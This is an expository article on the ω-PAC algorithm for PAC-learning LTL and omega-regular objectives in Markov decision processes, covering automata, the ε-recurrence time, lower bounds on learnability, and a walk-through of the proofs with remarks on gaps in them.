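# PAC learning for LTL and omega-regular objectives: the work of Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi

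## Temporal-logic objectives and what a learning guarantee promises

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know. The agent tries actions, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The reinforcement-learning algorithm ω-PAC replaces the reward with a requirement written in logic, such as "stay out of the trap and keep returning to both of these places". Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), all at the University of Colorado Boulder, introduced the algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* and proved that, with high probability, it comes close to the best achievable result after a bounded number of observations. The published version (2024) is in the AAAI conference proceedings, in the track on safe, robust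 and responsible AI.

### From rewards to formulas

A designer who uses a reward has to work out which numbers will produce the behaviour they want, and a mistake trains the agent to do something else. In CU Boulder's *Trivedi seeks to democratize artificial intelligence through CAREER award* (2022), Trivedi compared reinforcement learning to training a dog, and a reward at the wrong time to mis-training the dog to bark at the sight of food. The article's more serious examples are a program that damages a power grid and one that makes racially biased decisions about home loans.

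A reward that looks sensible can lead an agent to choose the policy less likely to meet its objective. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies for a task that succeeds only if some event keeps happening forever. The first produces the event every tenth step. The second has an even chance of producing it at every step or never producing it. An agent that earns one unit per event averages 0.1 per step with the first policy and 0.5 with the second, so it will choose the second, although the first is certain to succeed and the second succeeds only half the time.

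The group writes the requirement in a formal language, where it has one exact meaning, and uses software to translate it into a reward. In *Mungojerrie*, a 2023 description of their software tool, Hahn, Perez and colleagues aim to "compile" an objective into a reward. They want the translation to be faithful, so that maximising the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the objective, and effective, so that learning is quick. They can prove that a translation is faithful, but only experiments can establish that it is effective. According to the abstract of the US National Science Foundation grant behind the project, the group had safety-critical uses in mind from the start. In March 2026, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues still gave the same motive in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, where they described writing rewards by hand as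 tedious and prone to error.

The 2018 work, presented at a conference in 2019, gave a faithful translation into rewards for every omega-regular objective, meaning any objective on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. It was designed for model-free learners, which improve their choice of actions without estimating the environment's probabilities. If such a learner converges to the policy with the most reward, that policy also best satisfies the formula. This guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound how far the policy may fall short after a finite number of steps. ω-PAC provides such a bound and is model-based, so it first estimates the probabilities and then computes a policy from them.

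### Environments, runs and policies

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state, and a transition function P, where P(x, a, y) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state y. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Perez and colleagues use a small grid as an example. The agent has four diagonal actions. "North-east" moves it north or east with probability 0.4 each, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. One cell is a trap that the agent cannot leave. The task is to visit two other cells, s and g, again and again.

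A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may consult the whole history, and it is positional if it assigns one fixed action to each state. Once a policy π is in place, chance alone decides what happens, so there is a definite probability p(π) that a run meets the objective. This is the satisfaction probability. Write p* for the best value that any policy can reach. A policy is ε-optimal if

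p(π) ≥ p* − ε.

An ε-optimal policy satisfies the objective with probability within ε of the best achievable, which may be below 1. If the trap catches even the best policy in 40% of runs, an ε-optimal policy with ε = 0.05 may satisfy the objective in as few as 55% of runs.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements on infinite runs. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to state what a program or circuit must do. Its formulas are built from propositions, which are labels such as "safe" or "goal" that hold in some states and not in others. Formulas combine propositions using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step until then. Two more operators can be defined from these. F φ ("finally") means that φ holds now or at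 some later step, and G φ ("globally") means that φ holds now and at every later step.

"G safe" requires that the run never leave the safe states, and "F goal" requires that it reach the goal at least once. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write several standard control exercises this way. Balancing a pole on a cart is "G up", and driving an underpowered car out of a valley is "F goal". Swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is "F G up", which means that from some moment on the pendulum is always up.

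Reversing those two operators gives a different requirement. G F s means that at every moment a visit to s still lies ahead, so the run visits s infinitely often. The task in the grid is

G F s ∧ G F g,

where ∧ is "and". The formula sets no deadline and no frequency. A run that takes a thousand steps between visits satisfies it as fully as one that takes ten.

The formulas differ in what a finite part of a run can prove. Once a run reaches the goal, it satisfies F goal whatever happens next, but a run that has not reached the goal may still do so. One unsafe state proves that a run violates G safe, but no finite number of safe states proves that it satisfies the formula. For G F s ∧ G F g, no finite sequence of labels can prove either satisfaction or violation.

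### Automata and the product MDP

The agent in the grid should head for s or g depending on which it visited last, but the current cell does not contain that information. An omega-automaton supplies it. This is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run one by one and changes state as it goes. Three states are enough for G F s ∧ G F g. The table gives the state that follows each label, with "s next" as the starting state.

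| Current state | after label s | after label g | after neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| s next | g next | s next | s next |
| g next | g next | round complete | g next |
| round complete | g next | s next | s next |

The automaton enters the state "round complete" each time the run has visited s and later g. The run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters this state infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, which marks certain states as accepting and requires a run to pass through accepting states infinitely often.

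Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular objective (F G up is one example), so the literature also uses parity and Rabin conditions. A parity condition numbers the states and accepts or rejects a run according to whether the highest number that recurs forever is odd or even. A Rabin condition lists pairs of sets of states and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. ω-PAC works with all three conditions. Existing programs can convert any LTL formula into an equivalent omega-automaton, but some omega-regular objectives have no equivalent LTL formula.

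Each state of the product MDP is a pair (x, q), where x is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. Taking action a in (x, q) leads to (y, q′) with probability P(x, a, y) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads the label of x, and with probability 0 otherwise. A deterministic automaton adds no randomness, so the only unknown probabilities in the product are those of the environment.

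The learner therefore does not need to know the environment to build the product. It takes a step, observes the next state, advances the automaton by one transition and records the pair of states. Perez and colleagues also allow some automata that have a choice of successor state, and treat that choice as part of the action. This is safe only if the automaton is "good for MDPs", meaning that the best satisfaction probability in the product equals the best in the environment. Deterministic automata always have this property.

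In the product, the objective is a condition on which states recur, and for Büchi, parity and Rabin conditions some positional policy is always optimal. Given the probabilities, a computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the product. The policy depends only on the current pair of environment and automaton states, but in the original environment it needs memory, because the agent must run the automaton alongside and use its current state to choose each move. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, with s at the left end and g at the right. A positional policy for the corridor must fix one direction for the middle cell, so it can't keep visiting both ends. A positional policy for the product can, by going right from (middle, g next) and left from the other two pairs with the middle cell. Tossing a coin in the middle cell would also work here, but Yang and colleagues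 note that optimal policies for LTL objectives need memory in general.

### The PAC guarantee

"Probably approximately correct" is a standard of success that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 for learning from examples. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. A learning algorithm meets the standard if the policy π that it returns satisfies

Pr( p(π) ≥ p* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

in every environment, whatever values of ε and δ the user picks. Efficiency is a further demand. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, the number of sampled transitions may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

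This definition involves both the probability that training produces a good enough policy, which depends on the random training data, and the probability that the policy succeeds on a given run. If the best achievable satisfaction probability is 0.9, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine training sessions in ten end with a policy that succeeds in at least 85% of its runs. The policy from any other session may be arbitrarily bad.

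Another version of the standard limits the total number of mistakes an agent makes over its entire run. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its current policy is worse than ε-optimal on at most polynomially many time steps. These steps may come at any time. The sample bound for ω-PAC is of this kind.

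Strehl and colleagues were writing about discounted reward, in which a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its face value, with γ a number below 1. For R-MAX, the algorithm on which ω-PAC is modelled, they give a bound of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor appears in the bound, but the transition probabilities of the environment do not.

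They can be absent because a small error in the estimated probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly. This fact is the simulation lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out its exact form. Suppose that the true and estimated probabilities for the next state differ by at most η in total, summed over all next states, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Run the same policy in the true environment and in the estimated one. At each step the two distributions over states keep at least a fraction 1 − η/2 of their previous overlap, so after t steps they still share at least (1 − η/2)^t of their probability. The share that has drifted apart keeps growing, but the discount shrinks whatever is at stake in later steps. If the rewards are known exactly, adding up the steps gives

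|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η/2)),

where V and V̂ are the policy's values in the true and the estimated environment.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no smaller bound is possible. In the true environment, the first state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the agent never leaves it. In the estimated environment, the agent moves at each step with probability η/2 to a second state, which gives no reward and which it can never leave. When this probability is 0.001, the formula gives these values.

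| Discount factor γ | Value without the leak | Value with the leak | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.91 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500.25 | 50% |

If every policy's value in the estimated environment is within e of its true value, the learner loses at most 2e by choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. The best policy's estimated value is at most e below its true value. The chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high, and its true value is at most e below that estimate. So γ and ε together determine how accurate the estimated probabilities must be, and standard statistical bounds then give a sufficient number of samples for each state and action, however small the true probabilities are.

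The table also shows how much this argument depends on the discount, since the same leak lowers the value more as γ approaches 1. An LTL objective has no discount, and any leak, however small, reduces the probability of satisfying "stay in the first state forever" from 1 to 0.

Translating the formula into a discounted reward does not remove the difficulty. Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that some LTL objectives have no equivalent discounted reward on the same MDP, even if the reward function has internal state. The group's 2018 translation changes the MDP instead. Each accepting transition ends the episode with probability 1 − ζ and gives a reward of 1 when it does. Maximising this reward maximises the satisfaction probability only if ζ is close enough to 1, and how close it must be depends on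 the environment, which the learner does not know. Yang and colleagues therefore class the 2019 version of that work as a method for a relaxed objective, which matches LTL only in a limit that no learner reaches. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), PAC guarantees for LTL in general require further information about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability.

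## Why the size of the environment is not enough, and the ε-recurrence time

### The two-state example

Perez and colleagues use a two-state environment to show why a learner needs further information. The agent starts in s₀, and the objective, G s₀, is to stay there forever. Action a always keeps the agent in s₀. Action b keeps it there with probability 1 − p and otherwise moves it to s₁, which it can never leave. Always choosing a satisfies the objective with probability 1, while always choosing b satisfies it with probability 0, however small p is, because the agent runs the same risk at every step and eventually moves to s₁.

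A learner that does not know which action leaks has to find out by sampling. Suppose it takes 1,000 samples of b. If p is 0.01, it will almost certainly see a leak. If p is 10⁻⁶, it sees none in 99.9% of training sessions, and its data look the same as if b were safe. Always guessing a does not help, because there is a mirror-image environment in which a leaks and b is safe. Taking more samples does not help either, because for any number fixed in advance, p can be so small that the learner will probably see no leak. All these environments have two states and two actions, so the learner cannot tell from their size how many samples it needs.

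With a discounted reward, the learner could miss so small a leak and lose little value. Average reward has the same problem as LTL. If each step in s₀ gives a reward of 1, a leak of any size lowers the long-run average of always choosing b from 1 to 0.

### Which formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, so this problem affects every LTL formula that is not. A formula is finitary if there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of a run always settle whether the run satisfies it. "Safe now and at the next step" and "safe for 100 steps" are finitary, but G safe, F goal and G F s ∧ G F g are not. For a finitary formula, the learner can turn the objective into a reward that it collects within H steps, and PAC algorithms for such rewards already exist.

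For the other direction, they use two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, each of which moves it out of g with probability p and otherwise leaves it there. In one environment, the first action leads to h and the second to q; in the other, the actions are swapped. The agent can't get from q to h, and the objective is F h (eventually reach h). The best policy in each environment succeeds with probability 1.

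Until the learner has seen an exit from g, it cannot tell which of the two environments it is in. No policy does well in both, because a run that ends in h in one environment would have ended in q in the other. A policy's two success probabilities therefore add up to 1, and for ε below 1/2 it cannot be ε-optimal in both. So a learner that has seen no exit must fail at least half the time in one of the environments. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, which means that the failure probability δ is at least half of that. Solving for N gives

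N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 160 samples when p is 0.01 and 1.6 million when p is 10⁻⁶. As p approaches 0, the bound grows without limit for any δ below 1/2. (At δ = 1/2 a coin toss would do.)

Better exploration does not solve this problem. The proof holds even if the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any chosen state and action. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which has to follow its own runs or restart from the beginning, can do no better. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the paired environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples they needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times in ten rose steeply as p fell.

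To extend the bound beyond F h, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating pattern that satisfies the formula, but where a run can still violate the formula by leaving the pattern after any number of repetitions. For G safe, the pattern is an endless series of safe steps, and one unsafe step violates the formula. For G F s ∧ G F g, the pattern alternates between s and g, and a run violates the formula if it never visits s again. Some formulas have the opposite kind of pattern, which violates the formula, but which a run can leave at any time to satisfy it. For F goal, this pattern is never reaching the goal. Yang and colleagues call both kinds "uncommittable" and prove that every non-finitary formula has at least one.

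They then build the pattern into a larger version of the paired environments. A loop of states, labelled with the repeating pattern, replaces g, and the labels beyond the two exits make a run satisfy the formula exactly when it leaves towards h. Learning the formula in these environments is the same problem as learning F h, so the same bound applies. The number of states depends on the formula and stays fixed as p shrinks.

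### Safety objectives and small errors

Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan reached a similar result at the same time. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, they proved that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety objectives, which require a run to stay within a set of safe states. They attribute this to a lack of what they call robustness. An objective is robust if the best policy for the estimated environment is nearly optimal in the true one whenever the estimated probabilities are close enough to the true ones. Discounted reward is robust by the simulation lemma, but safety is not. In one of their examples, always choosing the first action is certain to succeed. An arbitrarily small change to two of the probabilities makes the second action the only optimal choice, even though that action is certain to fail in the original environment.

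The PAC-MDP standard limits the number of mistakes over a learner's whole run, so the proof has to count them. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most N mistakes, where a mistake is a policy that is not ε-optimal. Alur and colleagues take two environments that differ only in where a tiny leak is, chosen so that no policy is ε-optimal in both. If the leak is small enough, the algorithm's first 2N + 1 samples will probably miss it, and its first 2N + 1 policies will then be the same in both environments. Each of these policies is a mistake in at least one environment, so the algorithm makes more than N mistakes in one of them, which breaks the guarantee.

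These theorems exclude any bound that holds in every environment and depends only on |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and the formula, even one that grows faster than a polynomial. They do not exclude a bound that also depends on some other property of the environment, or algorithms that converge to an optimal policy without any bound.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* contains an algorithm that converges without a bound. It works in stages, guessing that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and halving ε and δ each time. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it produces is optimal. When that stage comes depends on the true smallest probability and on the gap between the best and the next-best policies, so a user who knows neither cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

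### The ε-recurrence time

Perez and colleagues instead add one property of the environment to the bound. Fixing a positional policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state. A bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) of the chain is a set of states that a run cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a BSCC and then visits all of its states infinitely often. Whether the run meets a Büchi, parity or Rabin condition therefore depends only on which BSCC it enters. In the product MDP for the grid task, for example, a run succeeds exactly when its BSCC contains a "round complete" state.

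The learner sees only finite runs, so it matters how long a run must be to show which bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) it ends up in. The ε-recurrence time of a Markov chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T from the starting state visits every state of some BSCC twice. The second visit is meant to show that the run can return to the state. For an MDP, T is the largest ε-recurrence time of any positional policy. For an LTL objective, T is defined on the product MDP, where positional policies suffice.

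In their introduction, Perez and colleagues describe T informally as the expected time for a set of recurring states to be visited twice. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires a run of length T to be long enough with probability 1 − ε. The two-state example shows the difference. Under action b, the only BSCC that a run can reach is s₁ by itself, so the run has to leave s₀ and then spend two time steps in s₁. If p is 0.01, the agent leaves after 100 steps on average, but 37% of runs are still in s₀ at that point. For ε = 0.05, the run needs n steps to leave, where

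1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95,

and one more step for the second visit. This gives T ≈ 300. Under action a, the run visits s₀ twice straight away. The T of the MDP is the larger value, about 300, so a policy that nobody would want to use can determine T.

If the user does not know T but does know p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability, Lemma 1 gives an upper bound for a Markov chain:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

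The proof assumes that, in the worst case, a run must follow one particular path of |S| steps to visit every state, which happens with probability at least p_min^|S|. The formula takes the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability 1 − ε/2, then doubles it to allow for a second success. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and is very loose even for the two-state example.

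| Leak probability p | Average steps before the leak | T for action b at ε = 0.05 | Bound on T from Lemma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | about 300 | about 148,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 15 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | about 3 million | about 15 trillion |

T can be small even when p_min is small. For example, a transition with probability 10⁻⁹ may just be a shortcut between two states that the run visits often anyway, in which case it hardly affects T.

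In the two-state example, T and the lower bound of Yang and colleagues both grow in proportion to 1/p, so a sample bound that may grow with T is consistent with their theorem. A learner that knows T can also work out when to stop sampling. If T is at most 300 at ε = 0.05, then b either never leaks or leaks with a probability of about 0.01 or more. A leak with that probability would appear at least once in 460 samples about 99% of the time, so the learner can treat b as safe if it sees none.

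Perez and colleagues also sketch how T would help in a Markov chain, where there are no actions to choose. The learner samples runs of length T and draws a graph of the transitions in each one. It counts a run as a success if the BSCC of that graph meets the objective. Stopping the runs at length T changes the expected share of successes by at most ε. Estimating that share from a limited number of runs adds another error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of runs is at least

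ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is 600 runs, and the estimate is within 0.1 of the true satisfaction probability. ω-PAC, which also has to choose actions, uses T as the length of its training runs.

### Return mixing time and transient time

Two older measures also describe how quickly a policy settles into its long-run behaviour. One is the ε-return mixing time, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for average reward and which R-MAX also uses. It measures how long a policy takes to bring its average reward to within ε of the long-run average. Suppose that s₀ gives a reward of 1 per step and s₁ gives 0. With p = 0.01, always choosing b has a long-run average of 0, and the average so far falls to 0.05 after about 2,000 steps. If both states give the same reward, the average equals its long-run value from the first step, even though the transitions are unchanged. The ε-return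 mixing time therefore depends on the reward function, which an omega-regular objective does not come with, while the ε-recurrence time needs only the transitions.

The transient time, B, is also defined without a reward. It is the expected number of steps before a run enters a BSCC, for the slowest positional policy and the worst starting state. In the two-state example with p = 0.01, B is 100. Unlike B, T also includes the time the run takes to go round the BSCC.

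Wagner, Witzman and Ong showed in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* that a bound on B is enough for a PAC guarantee if the task is to reach a state that the agent then never leaves, but not if the task is to visit some states infinitely often.

In their example, the agent has to visit t₀ or t₁ infinitely often. From the starting state, action a leads to t₀, where the agent stays, or to a dead end, each with probability 1/2. Action b leads to t₁, from which the agent always moves to u₁. At u₁, action b returns the agent to t₁ with probability β and otherwise keeps it at u₁.

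If β is 0, the agent visits t₁ only once, so its best choice is a, which succeeds half the time. If β is positive, however small, choosing b forever succeeds with probability 1. A learner that has to come within 1/4 of the best result must tell these cases apart. In both cases every policy reaches a BSCC within two steps, so B is at most 2 and gives no information about β.

Wagner and colleagues therefore add a second quantity. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and travel between any two states. Let p now stand for a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside the largest such components. With a generative model, their algorithm needs

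Õ(1/p + B/ε²)

samples for each state-action pair, where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. It uses the 1/p samples to find out which transitions exist inside the components, and the B/ε² samples to estimate the chances of reaching each component. A rare transition inside a component only has to appear in the data once, because an agent that stays there can keep trying until it happens. This is why 1/p is not divided by ε² as well.

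They also proved a lower bound that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The 1/p part is necessary even if B is at most 3 and the learner only has to come within 1/8 of the best result with probability 3/4. The lower bound applies to a single recurrence objective, without the additional constraint named in the paper's title.

A bound on T, unlike a bound on B, rules out a very small positive β in this example. Neither paper says so, but it follows from the definition of T. If β is positive, t₁ and u₁ together form a BSCC under the policy that always chooses b. The run leaves t₁ at once and can return only by the rare transition from u₁. It needs about 3/β steps to return with probability 0.95. So if T is at most 300 at ε = 0.05, β is either 0 or at least about 0.01, and a few hundred samples at u₁ are enough to tell which.

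The definition has a gap for the same reason. Suppose the agent stays at t₁ with probability 0.99 at each step. It will then nearly always visit t₁ twice before it leaves, and u₁ twice soon afterwards. At ε = 0.05, about 320 steps are enough for two visits to each state, however small β is. If T only counts visits, it no longer limits how small β can be, and no algorithm could guarantee a near-optimal policy from a sample bound based on T.

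The gap closes if "twice" means two full rounds, where the run visits every state of the BSCC and then visits them all again. In the second round, the run must return from u₁ to t₁, which again takes about 3/β steps. Perez and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their proof of Lemma 1 already allows for two full rounds.

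## The ω-PAC algorithm and the proof of its guarantee

### The procedure

ω-PAC takes as inputs the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, the ε-recurrence time T, the parameters ε and δ, and a threshold k. For an LTL objective it works in the product MDP, so |S| counts pairs of environment and automaton states. The learner does not need to know in advance which transitions are possible.

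The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state and where each attempt led. A state-action pair is "known" once it has k samples and "unknown" until then. The learner builds a model of the environment from these counts. For a known pair, the model uses the observed frequencies. An unknown pair always leads to an extra state, the accepting sink. A run that enters the sink never leaves it and counts as meeting the objective. Under a Büchi condition, for example, the sink is one more accepting state.

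The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Compute a positional policy that is optimal in the model.
2. Stop and return this policy if all actions are known at every state that it can reach within T steps in the model.
3. Otherwise, run the policy in the real environment for T steps from the starting state.
4. Add the observed transitions to the counts, except for pairs that are already known.

Each run begins again at the starting state, so a learner that falls into a trap loses one run but can keep training. The learner ignores further samples of a known pair, so each estimate uses exactly k samples and never changes afterwards. R-MAX, as Strehl and colleagues describe it, does the same.

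In their pseudocode, Perez and colleagues check the stopping rule right after step 4, before computing a new policy. An algorithm that followed the pseudocode literally could return a policy that the last update showed to be bad. The proof needs a policy that is optimal in the final model, which the order of steps given above provides.

The rule also requires all actions to be known, while the proof uses only the actions that the policy takes. This matters when actions tie. In the two-state example, where a is safe and b leaks, suppose the learner has sampled a k times and b never. Both actions now look certain to succeed. If the learner keeps choosing a, b stays unknown and the algorithm never stops. If the rule required only the policy's actions to be known, the algorithm could stop at once and correctly return a. Alternatively, the learner could choose an action with too few samples whenever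 the current state has one, as Strehl and colleagues recommend for R-MAX.

### Optimism as a way to explore

The accepting sink comes from R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), which uses a model where every unfamiliar action leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. Researchers already used this kind of optimism as a rule of thumb, and Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that it leads to efficient learning. An optimal policy in the optimistic model either reaches unfamiliar actions often enough to learn from them or performs nearly as well as possible without them. The algorithm therefore needs no separate rule for choosing between exploring and using what has been learned.

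The two-state example shows how the learner comes to reject a bad action. At first, every state-action pair is unknown, so every policy has value 1 in the model. Suppose the learner starts with b. After k samples, it has an estimate of the probability that b leads to s₁, but b still has value 1 because the actions at s₁ are unknown and the model counts them as successes. The learner may therefore keep choosing b, and its runs will keep ending in s₁, where it tries both actions. Once both are known, s₁ is a dead end in the model, so the value of b falls from 1 to 0 and the learner switches to a.

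### How many samples make a pair known

The proof first has to show that the estimates for known pairs are accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed frequency based on k independent samples differs from the true probability by more than α with probability at most

2 · exp(−2α²k).

This is the core of Lemma 2. Perez and colleagues want each transition probability to be within α = ε/(|S|T) of its true value. They allow each state-action pair a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|), so that the failures of all pairs together add up to at most δ. Solving for k gives

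k = ⌈ |S|²T² · ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2ε²) ⌉.

The threshold in the original R-MAX paper grows with the cube of |S|T/ε, so this one, which grows with the square, is an improvement.

Lemma 2 covers all successor states of a pair at once, but its proof fixes one successor and applies Hoeffding's inequality to that one alone. On this reading, the failure probability of δ/(|S||A|) pays for only one of up to |S| estimates. Brafman and Tennenholtz count in the same way, with one probability for each state and combination of actions. A union bound repairs the step. If each of the |S|²|A| possible transitions gets a failure probability of δ/(|S|²|A|), the total is again at most δ, and the logarithm in k becomes

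ln(2|S|²|A|/δ).

This is at most twice the original logarithm, so k at most doubles. With 12 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, k rises by 36%. Wagner and colleagues use a union bound over all |S|²|A| transitions to limit the chance of missing one.

Lemma 2 also includes the fact that an impossible transition always has an estimated probability of exactly 0, because the learner never observes it. An estimate of 0 doesn't prove that a transition is impossible, since k samples may miss one that is possible but very rare.

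### From accurate probabilities to a 6ε-optimal policy

Small errors in single transitions could still add up over a run. Lemma 3 limits their total effect. If every transition probability is within α of its true value, the chance of reaching a given state within T steps falls by at most α|S|T, which equals ε when α = ε/(|S|T).

The lemma is correct, but the printed proof has a gap. For each step, Perez and colleagues compare the chance of reaching the target in the true chain with that in the estimated chain, given that the run has not reached it yet. They assume that these two chances differ by at most α|S|. However, the runs that have not reached the target may be distributed differently over the states in the two chains. Suppose a run reaches its target with probability 0.1 at each step and falls into a dead end with probability 10⁻⁶, which the learner estimates as 0.001. Among runs that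 have not reached the target after 40 steps, the chance of reaching it at the next step is about 10% in the true chain but 5.9% in the estimated one. With three states, α|S| is only 0.3 percentage points. The chance of reaching the target within 41 steps still differs by less than one percentage point between the chains, well within the limit in Lemma 3.

Brafman and Tennenholtz had already proved the needed bound in another way. They start with the true chain and replace its probabilities with the estimated ones, one time step at a time. Each replacement changes the probabilities of all T-step paths by at most α|S| in total, because the steps before and after it stay the same. After T replacements, the total change is at most α|S|T. This argument covers any event that depends only on the first T steps, which is useful because Lemma 4 is about which states a run has visited and how often.

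Lemma 4 extends the result from T steps to infinite runs. Let p and p′ be the satisfaction probabilities of a fixed positional policy in the true and the estimated chain. The definition of T implies that a run of T steps in the true chain visits every state of some BSCC twice with probability at least 1 − ε. Lemma 3 implies that a run in the estimated chain visits every state of one of these sets twice with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

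Each such set is also a BSCC of the estimated chain. A run there cannot leave it, because every transition out of the set is impossible in the true chain and so has an estimated probability of 0. The repeated visits are supposed to show that the run can still travel between all its states. The set then has the same recurring states in both chains, so it either meets the objective in both or fails in both. The chances of reaching a successful set within T steps differ by at most ε, and at most 2ε of the probability belongs to runs that have not settled by then. Therefore

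|p′ − p| ≤ 3ε.

The gap in the definition of T matters here, because a run such as t₁, t₁, u₁, u₁ contains no return from u₁ to t₁. If the return is rare enough, the learner may estimate its probability as 0 and still be within α of the truth. If it does, and the objective is to keep visiting t₁, the true satisfaction probability is 1 but the estimate is 0, which contradicts Lemma 4. The proof works with two full rounds, because the run then contains a path from each state to every other.

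In the two-state example, the lemma works as intended. At ε = 0.05, T for action b is about 3/p, where p is the probability of the leak. The required accuracy is then

α = 0.05 / (2 × 3/p) = p/120.

An estimate of 0 for the leak would be wrong by p, which is 120 times the permitted error, so an accurate model must give the leak a nonzero probability. This holds however small the leak is, because a smaller leak means a larger T and a larger k.

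Theorem 1 combines these results. The learner's model is accurate for known pairs but deliberately wrong for unknown ones, so Lemma 4 does not apply to it directly. Perez and colleagues therefore define a second model, which agrees with the learner's model on known pairs and also has accurate probabilities for the unknown pairs that a run could reach within T steps. The proof uses this model as an intermediate step, but the learner never builds it.

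When ω-PAC stops, its policy meets only known pairs, so it has the same satisfaction probability in both models. It is the best policy in the optimistic model, and no policy can do better in the accurate model than the best one does in the optimistic model. The returned policy is therefore also optimal in the accurate model. Lemma 4 then applies twice. The best value in the accurate model is at most 3ε below p*, the best value in the true environment, and the returned policy loses at most another 3ε when it moves to the true environment. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, ω-PAC returns a policy π with

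p(π) ≥ p* − 6ε.

### How long the learner can follow a poor policy

Theorem 1 concerns the policy that ω-PAC returns, not how many samples the algorithm needs. To determine the number of samples, Perez and colleagues adapt the central lemma of R-MAX. Lemma 5 concerns a model that is exact for some pairs and sends all others to the accepting sink. If the best policy in this model is not α-optimal in the true environment (α is now any chosen error), then a run of T steps reaches one of those other pairs with probability at least α − ε.

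In the optimistic model, the policy satisfies the objective with probability at least p*, while its true probability is at least α lower than p*. Only runs that reach the sink can cause this difference, so at least a fraction α of runs must eventually reach it. By step T, all but a fraction ε of runs have settled into their final set of states, so at least a fraction α − ε have already reached an unknown pair.

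A poor policy thus produces new data, and there is a limit to how much new data the learner can collect. Each of the |S||A| pairs becomes known after k samples, so there can be at most k|S||A| visits to unknown pairs. If every run under a poor policy makes such a visit with probability at least ε, the number of these runs behaves like the number of coin tosses needed to get k|S||A| heads. Theorem 2 gives the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner's policy fails to be 9ε-optimal on at most

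C = T · ⌈ max( k|S||A|/ε , (k|S||A| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²) ) ⌉

steps. One δ covers inaccurate estimates, and the other covers an unlucky series of runs. Substituting k gives

C = Õ(|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴).

The 9ε is the sum of 3ε, for a policy that is not quite optimal in the accurate model, and the 6ε from Theorem 1. The proof seems to have a small omission. It shows that a policy that is not 9ε-optimal meets an unknown pair with probability at least ε in the model, but the learner runs in the true environment, where this probability may be lower by up to ε. Replacing 9ε with 10ε fixes this, because a policy that is not 10ε-optimal meets an unknown pair with probability at least 2ε in the model, and so at least ε in the true environment. The formula for C stays the same.

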